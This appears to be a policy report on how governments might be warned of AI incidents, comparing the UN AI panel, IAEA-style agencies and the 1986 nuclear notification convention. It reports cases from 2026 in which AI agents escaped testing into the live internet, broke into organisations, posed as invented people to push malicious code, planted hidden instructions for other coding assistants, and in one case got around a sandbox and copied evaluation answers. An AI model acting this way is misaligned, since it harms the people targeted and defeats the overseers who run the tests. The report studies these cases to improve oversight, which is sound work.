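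The panel produced the brief very quickly by the standards of UN science. Oweke notes that the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to produce each assessment. But the brief still came two months to the day after OpenAI revealed that its models were behind the attack, and the panel issued it unedited as world leaders gathered in New York. A ministry could use the brief to question a company about its training methods, but it came far too late to help Hugging Face's engineers in July.

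Governments' reactions to the panel seem to depend largely on what they think of the UN. The Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus, but the United States later criticised "the nontransparent way" the members were chosen. An American representative quoted by Inquirer Plus also said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. In September, President Trump told the Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In the same debate, President Lula of Brazil complained that technology companies were bypassing the UN and its panel, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Germany, Japan and Spain have helped pay for the panel's work, along with a private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund.

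The American view matters most for notification because the United States would be the state of origin for many of the messages. Its government is unlikely to send them voluntarily to a body whose selection it disputes.

### Looking for a way to receive urgent messages

Receiving an urgent or confidential message is a different job from summarising published research for 193 governments. Someone has to open the message, keep it from leaking, question the sender and tell the right people quickly. None of the provisions in the four-page resolution covers this work.

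The UN panel has no power to demand information from a government or a company. It may "consult informally with external experts", who are free to decline. It could still receive a warning, but a first report is usually incomplete, and the panel could not make the sender answer follow-up questions. EU lawmakers have given their scientific panel a formal role in warnings. Under Articles 90 and 91 of the AI Act, it can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that it suspects of posing a concrete risk, and it can ask the European Commission to demand information from the developer.

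The resolution also has no rules on handling secrets. The members have the status of UN experts on mission, and the regulations for such experts require discretion about unpublished official business. But that duty doesn't settle which of the 40 members may open a file or where they should store it. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* mentions that one member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. Before sending details of an unrepaired flaw to the panel, Anthropic would want to know that a competitor's employee would not see them.

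The panel has no permanent duty staff. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources". The preliminary report credits 21 people in the secretariat, with roles such as coordination, fundraising, communications and editing, but lists nobody as responsible for incidents. The panel's members have other jobs, so an official who wrote on a Friday night might well get no reply until Monday.

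The panel's closest thing to an urgent procedure is the thematic brief, which it can issue whenever it sees fit. However, briefs are public, so using one to pass on a confidential warning would make the warning public. The co-chairs' updates to the Assembly are meant for hearing governments' views, and two a year would be too few for urgent warnings.

While governments were negotiating the resolution, a March 2025 draft called for "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field". *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Oxford proposal, built on that wording and suggested a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. The AI Policy Lab (2025) asked for a panel that could give rapid, independent expertise on urgent problems. The Assembly adopted neither the draft's wording nor the Oxford structure. According to Oweke,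 this was because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text.

The vagueness gives the panel some discretion. According to Oweke, its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own rules of procedure, so they could adopt rules on confidentiality and name a contact for urgent messages. They could not oblige anyone to write to that contact, and they would have to find money to staff it. The Assembly could do more, since the panel has declared itself ready for "new tasks as set by Member States", and governments can reconsider its terms of reference in 2027, when they review the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the panel.

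### Breadth and independence

Supporters of the panel can point out that it includes experts from Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, countries that have no seat in the network of AI safety institutes. Ressa told UN News (2026) that no country can deal with AI alone and that the UN is the body that could provide a multilateral answer. Oweke is fairly critical of how governments designed the panel but still thinks no equivalent institution combines its scope, representation and gravitas.

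The panel's independence is another argument for notifying it. Its members promise not to take instructions from any government, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. That looks like an advantage now that Washington has asked companies to withhold models from the British institute. But the panel has no access to unreleased models to begin with, and its independence does not help it find out what a developer has discovered.

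How independent the panel is remains a matter of dispute. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that it has published no declarations of individual members' interests, no amounts or conditions for its donations, and no method for handling disagreement. They are careful to add that this is not evidence of capture. For notification, their most useful suggestion is a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must withdraw, since the panel would need those rules before it opened its first confidential message. (Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.)

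A harder problem is that the practices that make the panel's reports credible would slow its warnings. Ressa told reporters that the panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That is sensible for an annual report, but 40 people on several continents can't be expected to reach consensus overnight about one company's test results. Bengio likewise wants to separate what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate. A capability warning is nearly always an extrapolation, because nobody has yet done harm with the capability.

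On 13 October, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, was among around 400 scientists who called for an international body to oversee incident reporting and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). His support for the call suggests that he doesn't think the panel could do that work.

### Looking for patterns in old incidents

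A more modest role would suit the panel better. Governments, institutes and developers could send it short summaries of incidents and capability warnings, without names and after a delay of some months, and the panel could look for patterns that no single sender can see.

Several cases from 2026 could have been compared, including the Medicare intrusion, the false tip in Philadelphia and the British institute's test runs, but the facts reached different people at different times. A panel that received all the facts in one format could work out how often testers had left an agent connected to the live internet, or whether one developer's remedy had failed at another developer.

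The same method would work for dangerous abilities. If the panel learned that three unnamed developers had each found the same hacking skill in their newest models within six months, it could tell every government to expect that skill in other models soon. The warning would be useful to Peru and would reveal little to an attacker.

Removing names would give senders only limited protection, because so few companies build frontier models. Anyone who follows the news could identify the developer in a summary about an Australian Medicare portal. Delay would offer better protection, since attackers can do little with a flaw that everyone has repaired. Senders could hold a summary until the repair was complete, with a limit of perhaps six months so that they could not delay indefinitely.

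A developer that reports every near miss will look more dangerous than one that reports nothing, so each summary to the panel should give the number of test runs as well as the number of incidents. It should also record whether anyone outside the company has checked the account. Tucker and colleagues already criticise the panel for warning about developers' assessments of their own systems while relying heavily on evidence from developers, and unchecked summaries would make the problem worse.

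The panel may not be able to start this immediately, because its mandate covers "existing research" and it is doubtful that an unpublished incident summary counts. The senders could avoid this problem by publishing the summaries, or the Assembly could add the task in 2027. Either would be much easier than turning the panel into an emergency service.

### Other addresses at the UN

An urgent message to the UN would need to go to a permanent office. Chatham House, a London think tank, put forward the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) in its 2026 work on AI crises. ODET is part of the UN Secretariat and has permanent staff and a head with the rank of Under-Secretary-General, so it could forward a short notice to every government's mission in New York. It would only relay the notice, and the technical assessment would have to come from elsewhere.

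ODET's position among governments and other UN offices is less secure. Oweke writes that UN entities compete for mandates and money, and that member states were unwilling to give ODET the job of supporting the panel, preferring to draw on several UN bodies. ODET now coordinates the panel's secretariat anyway, with members from other agencies. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the panel's science and ODET, which has its own policies to pursue. That firewall would matter more if ODET also handled urgent alerts, because the same office would be managing crises and supporting the scientists who later judged its response.

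A state could also write to the Secretary-General, as parties to the Outer Space Treaty do. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General can bring a threat to international peace before the Security Council. This route might be right for an AI attack that two governments were close to blaming on each other, but it would be excessive for a flaw in pump controllers. The United States and China could also each veto any Council decision to act on the message.

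The Global Dialogue is open to all governments but meets for two days a year. The New York University Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends using the panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for planning the next session. That is a good use for both, but it does not involve urgent messages.

At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework to have independent oversight and listed sharing lessons from serious incidents among the summit's aims. Those lessons could go to the panel, and a framework could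 name ODET or another office to take the urgent calls. But Guterres has so far only asked for talks, and he leaves office at the end of December. His successor will have to persuade the US government, which has already told the Assembly it wants no global scheme for controlling AI.

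## Notifying a new agency modelled on the IAEA

People who want a stronger recipient than the UN's present bodies often propose an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman and two colleagues wrote that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need an international authority like the IAEA that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again said that the world might need something like the IAEA, but this time he stressed the ability to respond quickly as circumstances change.

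The IAEA inspects nuclear material and responds quickly to nuclear accidents under separate treaties. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must declare their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors then count fuel rods, take samples and check seals and cameras to find out whether a government has diverted material to make a bomb. When a government reports a nuclear accident, the agency's emergency centre, which operates around the clock, passes the report to other countries. The centre needs no inspectors to do this and can forward a report before anyone has checked it.

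Proposals for AI tend not to separate warning from inspection, which makes a warning service look as hard to set up as a worldwide inspectorate.

### What Chernobyl showed

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, and the staff first looked for a leak in their own plant. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked for an explanation and learned nothing. That evening, almost three days after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement a few sentences long.

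Those days mattered to neighbouring countries because radioactive iodine falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in children's thyroid glands. A child who takes ordinary iodine in time absorbs much less of it. Poland began handing out iodine on 29 April, relying on its own measurements, after the cloud had arrived. A warning on 26 April would have let it start sooner and keep cattle indoors. The Soviet government could have sent that warning without revealing anything about how its reactors worked, because Poland mainly needed to know the time and place of the accident and the wind direction.

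### What the 1986 Convention requires

Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave their final consent by signing that same day, and the convention took effect a month later (United Nations, 1986). The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (OECD-NEA) now counts 136 parties, including four international organisations.

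The duty to notify applies to accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, and that could matter for radiation safety in another state. It covers private plants as well as public ones. Nuclear weapons are not on the list of facilities, but the five recognised nuclear powers said they would voluntarily report accidents involving these weapons. Egypt referred to those promises when it ratified the treaty, according to the IAEA's collection of declarations.

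Article 2 requires the state where the accident happened to immediately tell the IAEA and every state that is or may be "physically affected" what kind of accident it was, when it happened and, where appropriate, exactly where. It can tell those states directly or through the agency. It must then promptly send whatever information it has that would help them limit the effects of the radiation.

Under Article 4, the IAEA must immediately pass the first message to all parties to the Convention, all its member states, any other state that may be physically affected, and the relevant international organisations. It gives the fuller information to any party or member state that asks.

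This is close to the arrangement in the invented Norwegian notice, except that Norway would no longer decide whose call to answer. A Peruvian official would ask the agency, which would have to reply, though a sender can weaken this duty by marking information as confidential.

Article 5 lists what the fuller message contains:

- the time, the nature of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location
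- the facility or activity involved
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident will probably develop
- the character of the release, such as its quantity and composition
- weather and water conditions that affect where the material will go
- the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site
- how the release will probably behave over time

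Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state need only report the data it has at the time, but it must send updates until the emergency ends. An AI treaty should copy both rules. A developer rarely knows on the first day why an agent left its test environment, and a state has less reason to delay its report if it may give an "assumed" cause.

Most of the list is easy to adapt to AI. The message would identify the model, the test or task it was performing, when it exceeded its limits and the systems it reached. The server addresses and accounts the model used would replace the weather report, since they help others work out where it may go next. Under protective measures, the message would list the connections to block and the passwords to change.

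Under such a treaty, once OpenAI told the US government in August 2026 about the Medicare intrusion, the US would have had to tell the Australian government and the agency at once. The agency would then have told all other governments, which could have searched their own logs for the same addresses. The drafters would have to leave out the word "physically", for the same reasons that the 2001 Articles on transboundary harm are hard to apply to stolen files.

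Article 2 of the Convention applies only to accidents, so a word-for-word copy for AI would cover incident reports and very little else. Drafters would also have to add provisions for capability warnings and advance notices.

### The Convention in use

Japan reported the emergency at the Fukushima nuclear plant to the IAEA on 11 March 2011, the day of the earthquake and tsunami, and the agency began passing on what it heard. But it knew little beyond what Japanese officials told it, and those officials were struggling to find out what was happening inside the reactors. Within a week the agency's director general had flown to Tokyo to ask for faster and fuller information.

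In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not occur naturally, but no state had notified the IAEA of an accident. The agency asked governments whether they had had one, and none reported one. In a 2019 study of the measurements, Masson and colleagues concluded that the most likely source was the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia's southern Urals, which Russia denied. The amounts reaching the rest of Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that even a leak at Mayak fell below the Convention's threshold for notification. The Convention gave the agency no power to inspect the site.

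That kind of silence would be easier to keep about AI. Sweden detected Chernobyl and countries across Europe detected the ruthenium with instruments they already had, but governments failed to notice OpenAI's agents on their own websites. A relay for AI notifications would therefore depend more on the sender's honesty than the IAEA's does.

Notification would also depend on the developer noticing the incident. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* says that the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face attack were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Even under a notification treaty, Anthropic would not have reported those break-ins before the summer, because it did not know about them.

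### Agencies that certify countries

Several proposals would have an AI agency check on national governments, as the IAEA does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) begins with national rules. Companies would notify their own government before a frontier training run, and might later have to submit a risk assessment or wait for approval. They would also report on their security, their large data centres and the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency would check whether each government was running this system properly. A linked agreement would bar governments without the agency's certificate from importing the most advanced AI chips.

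Robert Trager and colleagues proposed something similar in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their organisation would certify whole countries, much as international bodies already audit how well governments supervise airlines and shipping. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

Both schemes use trade to make governments regulate, and neither tells other countries much about a particular danger. Peru would learn that the United States had a working system for checking training runs, but not necessarily that testers in California had just found a model that could shut down water pumps. Certification would still help a relay, because it would put pressure on governments to collect the reports that a relay needs, which they often don't have now.

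Belfield expected the agency to grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, starting with joint tests and ending with trial inspections of data centres. That looks less likely than it did in 2024, because the network has since concentrated on measurement methods.

### An agency that licenses training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction, and they want to halt its development, potentially for decades. Their agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and let anyone carry out smaller ones.

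A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same thresholds and would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Before a training run in the middle range, the government would send the agency all the training code and an estimate of the run's size, and give agency staff supervised access to the data. If the agency did not respond within thirty days, the run would be approved, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked, subject to appeal. During training, it could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour.

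An agency with these powers could act on an advance notice better than almost any other recipient, since it could stop the training run itself. But governments would have few notices to give about frontier AI, because a company could not lawfully train a new frontier model by today's methods. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the limit.

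The agency would keep lawful runs secret and tell the other members about a run only if it decided that the run had broken the treaty. Kenya would have to rely on the agency's judgment, and how far it could trust that judgment might depend on who ran the agency. Scher and colleagues would start with a council of two members, the United States and China, and perhaps add others later. The annotated draft has a council of 15, with five seats reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members.

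### The scientists' letter of October 2026

Scientists have also asked for an international body. Fortune (2024) reported that a group of them wanted one that would make states adopt minimum safety measures, including registering models and agreeing on tripwires (signs of danger that would trigger a response). This proposal resembles the certification schemes. The body scientists asked for in 2026 was much more modest.

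*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), the October appeal that Yoshua Bengio signed, makes three recommendations. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of hacking should contain them much more securely, and keep them off the internet by default at first. An international body, designed with governments and with experts in both AI and cybersecurity, should standardise safe ways of giving models more access and keep a record of containment failures. Security incidents involving these failures "must be reported to the body and eventually made public".

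About 400 scientists from 34 countries had signed by 13 October, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Six days later, the Greek technology site InfoCom reported 499 signatories.

The letter covered by Nichols (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* does not mention inspections, licences or penalties, so the headline overstates what the signatories want. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the letter, compared the proposed body's work to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, he added that countries could report incidents together without adopting a single system of regulation.

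Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an example of how a shared record could help. InfoCom reports that the model got around a sandbox based on the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework and copied answers to an evaluation from GitHub, a public site for software. Anyone else who tests models with that framework would want to know how the model did this. The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency already run a similar reporting system for smaller events at power stations, separate from the emergency relay, so that operators elsewhere can look for the same weakness.

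The letter is incomplete as a plan for notification, though. It says that incidents must be reported but not who must report them or how soon, and as Arab48 points out, publishing it gave the proposed body no legal power over laboratories. The letter also does not ask the body to warn anyone. If the body had existed in August 2026 and OpenAI had filed a report, it could have recorded the Medicare intrusion and published the record months later without warning Australia in the meantime. One more sentence would fix this by requiring the body to tell the governments of countries whose systems are affected as soon as a report arrives. The letter would still not cover dangerous abilities that stay inside the laboratory, because finding one is not a containment failure.

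CNA notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. But an accident registry is well suited to preventing repeat engineering failures, so someone who agreed with LeCun about the risk could still support this part of the letter. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said a few days before the letter appeared that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. That may be true for Europe, but the Act doesn't require anyone to warn countries outside the EU, such as Kenya.

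The table compares the proposals with the 1986 Convention. A "mailbox" receives reports and forwards or records them, without checking them or giving permission.

| Scheme | What the agency receives | From whom | Powers | Kind of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 Convention | Accident reports | The state where the accident happened | Forwards them | Mailbox |
| Belfield | Evidence of how governments regulate frontier AI | Governments | Certifies governments; those without a certificate lose access to chips | Inspector |
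| Trager and colleagues | Evidence that a country's rules meet a common standard | Governments | Certifies countries; members restrict trade with the rest | Inspector |
| Scher and colleagues and the annotated draft | Training code, estimates of size, copies of models, locations of chips | Governments | Approves, monitors and pauses training runs; inspects data centres | Licensing body with inspectors |
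| October 2026 letter | Reports of containment failures | Not specified | Sets standards, keeps a registry, publishes | Mailbox |

### Five months or several decades

Critics of the nuclear comparison often say that an agency would come too late. The IAEA opened in 1957, but the NPT, which gave its inspectors most of their present work, took effect only in 1970. According to the annotated draft, the START treaty on nuclear arms took nine years to negotiate, with interruptions, and three more to enter into force. Belfield concedes that building the institutions he proposes "may take years or decades".

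All of these examples concern inspection or disarmament. The relay took only five months to set up, mainly because it required so little of anyone. Even North Korea signed the Convention and, according to the IAEA's list of declarations, promised to apply it provisionally before ratifying, citing the urgency of nuclear safety.

An agreement on AI notification would probably take at least the five months that the nuclear convention took. Chernobyl had just frightened governments across Europe, whereas the intrusions of 2026 mostly embarrassed people. The convention's drafters could also rely on the IAEA, which already had a staff, a budget and 29 years of experience. A relay for AI notifications would need a host, and governments could save a lot of time by giving the work to an existing office and deciding later whether it should become an agency.

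### Countries and companies that might not take part

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so any agency needs at least some cooperation from those two governments. The MIRI plan would fail without them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

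A relay could start without the United States, but it would be much weaker, mainly because it would miss warnings about abilities found in American laboratories. American companies already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which could forward a short alert if its confidentiality rules allowed. Victims could report too. The 1986 Convention requires the state where an accident happened to report it, but an AI treaty could also invite any government that detects a rogue agent to tell the agency, as Sweden might have done when it detected fallout from Chernobyl in 1986.

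The United States might accept a relay more readily than its speeches at the UN suggest. It objects to giving international bodies authority over AI, and a body that only forwards messages has none. It has also agreed to an incident channel with China, its main rival, so it evidently doesn't object in principle to telling other countries about accidents, though whether it would agree to tell all of them is much less certain.

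The Soviet state owned the reactor at Chernobyl, so the government that had to warn its neighbours also employed the people who knew what had happened. With AI, those people work for a private developer or one of its contractors. A treaty can address this by making the state answerable for companies under its jurisdiction, as the 1986 Convention does. But the state then needs a domestic law to get the facts from those companies, and the American laws that bind developers would not cover many of the incidents of 2026.

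Companies' voluntary disclosures have not always been good enough. According to The Record, security professionals said that disclosures after several of that summer's incidents fell short of what the rest of the technology industry expects. The article contrasts them with the British institute's account of its own test runs, which named the models, gave the number and nature of the incidents, said when staff detected them, and promised an independent review. A relay could base its reporting form on that account.

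### Counting chips instead of uranium

In 2023 Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House published an essay titled *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. The most common reason for this view is that inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing what remains, but they can't detect the theft of an AI model by checking whether it is still there. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so a shortfall of that size means something is wrong. An AI model is a file, and somebody can copy it onto a portable drive while leaving the original in place.

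Belfield and MIRI answer that inspectors should count chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive ones. Belfield writes that each of the dual-use goods on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The annotated draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that inspectors could visit.

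This answer is fair for now but may not last, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. A limit that is safe one year may be too loose the next. Scher and colleagues expect this and would let the agency change its thresholds. Belfield says his approach would lose much of its appeal if progress stopped depending on huge amounts of computing power, or if companies learned to spread training across many sites.

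None of this affects a relay, which doesn't have to count anything. Counting also would not have helped much with incidents. An inspector with a complete list of OpenAI's chips in June 2026 would have known where its agents were running, but not that one of them was reading files in an Australian portal.

The inspector's main advantage over a relay is with capability warnings. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a closed laboratory can say nothing, and no foreign monitoring station will detect it. A relay has no good remedy, but it could make silence riskier by asking every member government each quarter whether testers in its territory had found an ability above an agreed threshold, and requiring a written yes or no. Once the truth came out, a government would find a false written answer much harder to explain than a failure to send a warning.

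## Which recipients can assess what they are sent

Most countries lack the expertise to tell an alarming test result from an ordinary one, the UN's scientific panel found. If a relay sent the same warning to Japan and Peru, staff at Japan's AI safety institute could start on the technical annex within hours. Peru is not a member of the network of institutes, and its government may not employ anyone with the expertise to assess the warning.

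A sender might therefore decide to warn only the countries that can understand the annex. But using a warning takes more than understanding it. A recipient may need:

- technical staff who know how AI models behave and how tests of them can mislead
- computing power to repeat a test or try it on other models
- access to the model, or at least to the logs of what it did
- knowledge of which of its own systems are vulnerable
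- authority to have those systems patched or disconnected

Staff, computing power and access to a model help a recipient work out what the model can do, but preventing harm takes local knowledge and authority, which foreign testers lack. For example, people in Peru can find out which towns there depend on a vulnerable pump controller, and only the Peruvian authorities can order a plant to disconnect it. Peru therefore needs the warning even if it has no AI experts, spare computing power or access to the model.

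Some governments don't have a list of their vulnerable equipment either. They can still order their water companies to check.

### Money, staff and logs

Even the leading institutes have unequal resources. Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to national computing resources. Its American counterpart, CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would raise this to $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told lawmakers that the government struggles to recruit testers because they can earn far more in private companies.

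Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Published budgets suggest the funding is more than eight times CAISI's, at $1.30 to the pound. The article also describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but says no federal agency or AI company has a legal duty to listen to them. CAISI could therefore understand a foreign warning but have no power to make anyone act on it.

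Developers usually hold the logs, and funding doesn't give a recipient access to them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to find three break-ins by its Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). No foreign institute could have done that search without the company's records.

### What British testers found in July 2026

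The British institute (AISI) had the logs of its own tests. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise on simulated computer networks, run 122 times with seven models. Staff gave the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. The public cannot use the models in this configuration. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules.

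In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none.

In the most serious case, an agent posed as several invented people to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people, planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants, and left accounts and advice for other agents taking the same test. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

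Even this well-funded institute took three days to notice the behaviour, which began on 25 July. Staff discovered it on 28 July because their security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They ended all the runs within an hour, then searched the transcripts automatically and had experts read them. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, they had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts from earlier tests.

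AISI had the experts and the logs, but much of the activity took place on GitHub, which AISI does not own. AISI told GitHub about the activity before publishing, and they worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had approached. GitHub could help without repeating the test or having access to Mythos 5.

At first, AISI could not tell how likely such behaviour was in other settings, or whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported on simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers could also run models from other companies,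 and found similar results in them. A ministry that had read only the August report might have watched for just one Anthropic model.

### Preparedness in 24 countries

The broadest comparison of countries is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Its researchers looked for public evidence of 130 specific arrangements, such as a law or a joint exercise, grouped into 22 indicators. They placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator and treated the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". They did not calculate overall scores or rankings.

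The sample has 13 high-income countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Turkey and Vietnam are the upper-middle-income countries. Only Egypt, Ethiopia and India come from the poorer income groups.

| Indicator | Minimum for the top two tiers | Countries out of 24 |
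|---|---|---|
| International participation | Takes part in multilateral talks on AI and in the main international committee on AI standards, and has also joined a specialist safety body, taken part in joint tests or hosted a conference | 14 |
| Cross-border risk information | Has joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and has either an information-sharing agreement that covers AI or a joint safety notice with a foreign body | 7 |
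| Incident reporting | Has an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of handling an actual AI incident | 6 |

Twice as many countries meet the standard for international participation as for sharing risk information. A government can do well on participation by sending diplomats and standards experts to meetings. This is useful, but it doesn't prepare anyone to answer an urgent call. The joint exercise is more relevant, because officials who have practised with a foreign counterpart at least know whom to call.

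The world as a whole probably does worse than these figures suggest. The researchers took the availability of public information into account when choosing countries, and a government that publishes nothing about AI may well have done little about it. Neither Peru nor Kenya is in the sample. On the other hand, the researchers recorded a "no" whenever they found no evidence, so they will have missed secret arrangements between intelligence services. Their cut-off of 31 August 2026 also came before the United States and China agreed on their incident channel.

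The World Internet Conference found that high-income countries were better prepared overall, while the upper-middle-income and poorer groups were about equally prepared. The poorer group had only three countries, so its similarity to the upper-middle-income group means little. The indicators also don't measure whether a government knows which water plants or hospitals run vulnerable equipment. A country could therefore rank in the bottom tier for sharing information and still be able to protect its water pumps within a day of receiving a clear message.

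### When nobody has the evidence

Better-equipped recipients would not solve every problem, because some warnings depend on facts that nobody has collected or passed on. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined this by applying eight criteria to ten incidents. An assessor asks:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Do existing rules exclude the incident, for example because it is military?
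3. Did it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model, or a developer's loss of control? If so, it goes straight to an international response.
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be judged together?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
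8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The assessor then escalates the incident for international coordination, sends an alert so that others can learn or offer help, or discards it. Gomez and colleagues escalated five incidents, including a spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude against several countries. They sent alerts about two and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in which nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

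One of the alerts concerned an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The case resembles the British one, except that nobody had identified the model or the person running it. The British testers could recreate their incident because they knew which model and instructions they had used. Without that information, even a large team of experts could do little more than warn other maintainers.

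Gomez and colleagues attribute such failures to a process in which each step depends on the one before. Somebody must collect data, then people must agree on a definition of the harm, and only then can they set a threshold for reporting it. The data are often split between people who don't talk to each other. A developer may see its model help a user with a weapon but never learn what the user did next, while the police may find the weapon and know nothing about the conversation. Gomez and Machado report in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some Russian influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems and were discovered only through intelligence work and journalism. Requiring only developers to notify others would not have revealed these campaigns.

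Walking through ten cases can reveal gaps in a set of rules but can't measure how often the rules fail. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents to cover different kinds of risk, so their decision to escalate five does not suggest that half of all AI incidents need an international response. All ten were already documented, which leaves out incidents nobody noticed. The researchers also acknowledge that other assessors might reach different decisions.

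Two of the escalations, over Grok's sexualised images and psychological harm to chatbot users, look particularly open to dispute. Both depended on judging many small harms together as severe. When the researchers applied the scale's numerical descriptions, neither case reached the required severity in any single category. Escalating them may well have been right, but the decision required judgement beyond the written criteria.

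### Ways to share expertise

Gomez and colleagues count a country's lack of capacity as a reason for international coordination. That seems right, and the quickest way to help is for the sender to attach a plain-language assessment to the raw notice, explaining what the danger is, which equipment it affects and what to do first. Countries with experts can check the assessment against the raw notice. Writing it takes a few hours and perhaps a translator, though a developer or government embarrassed by the finding may play it down.

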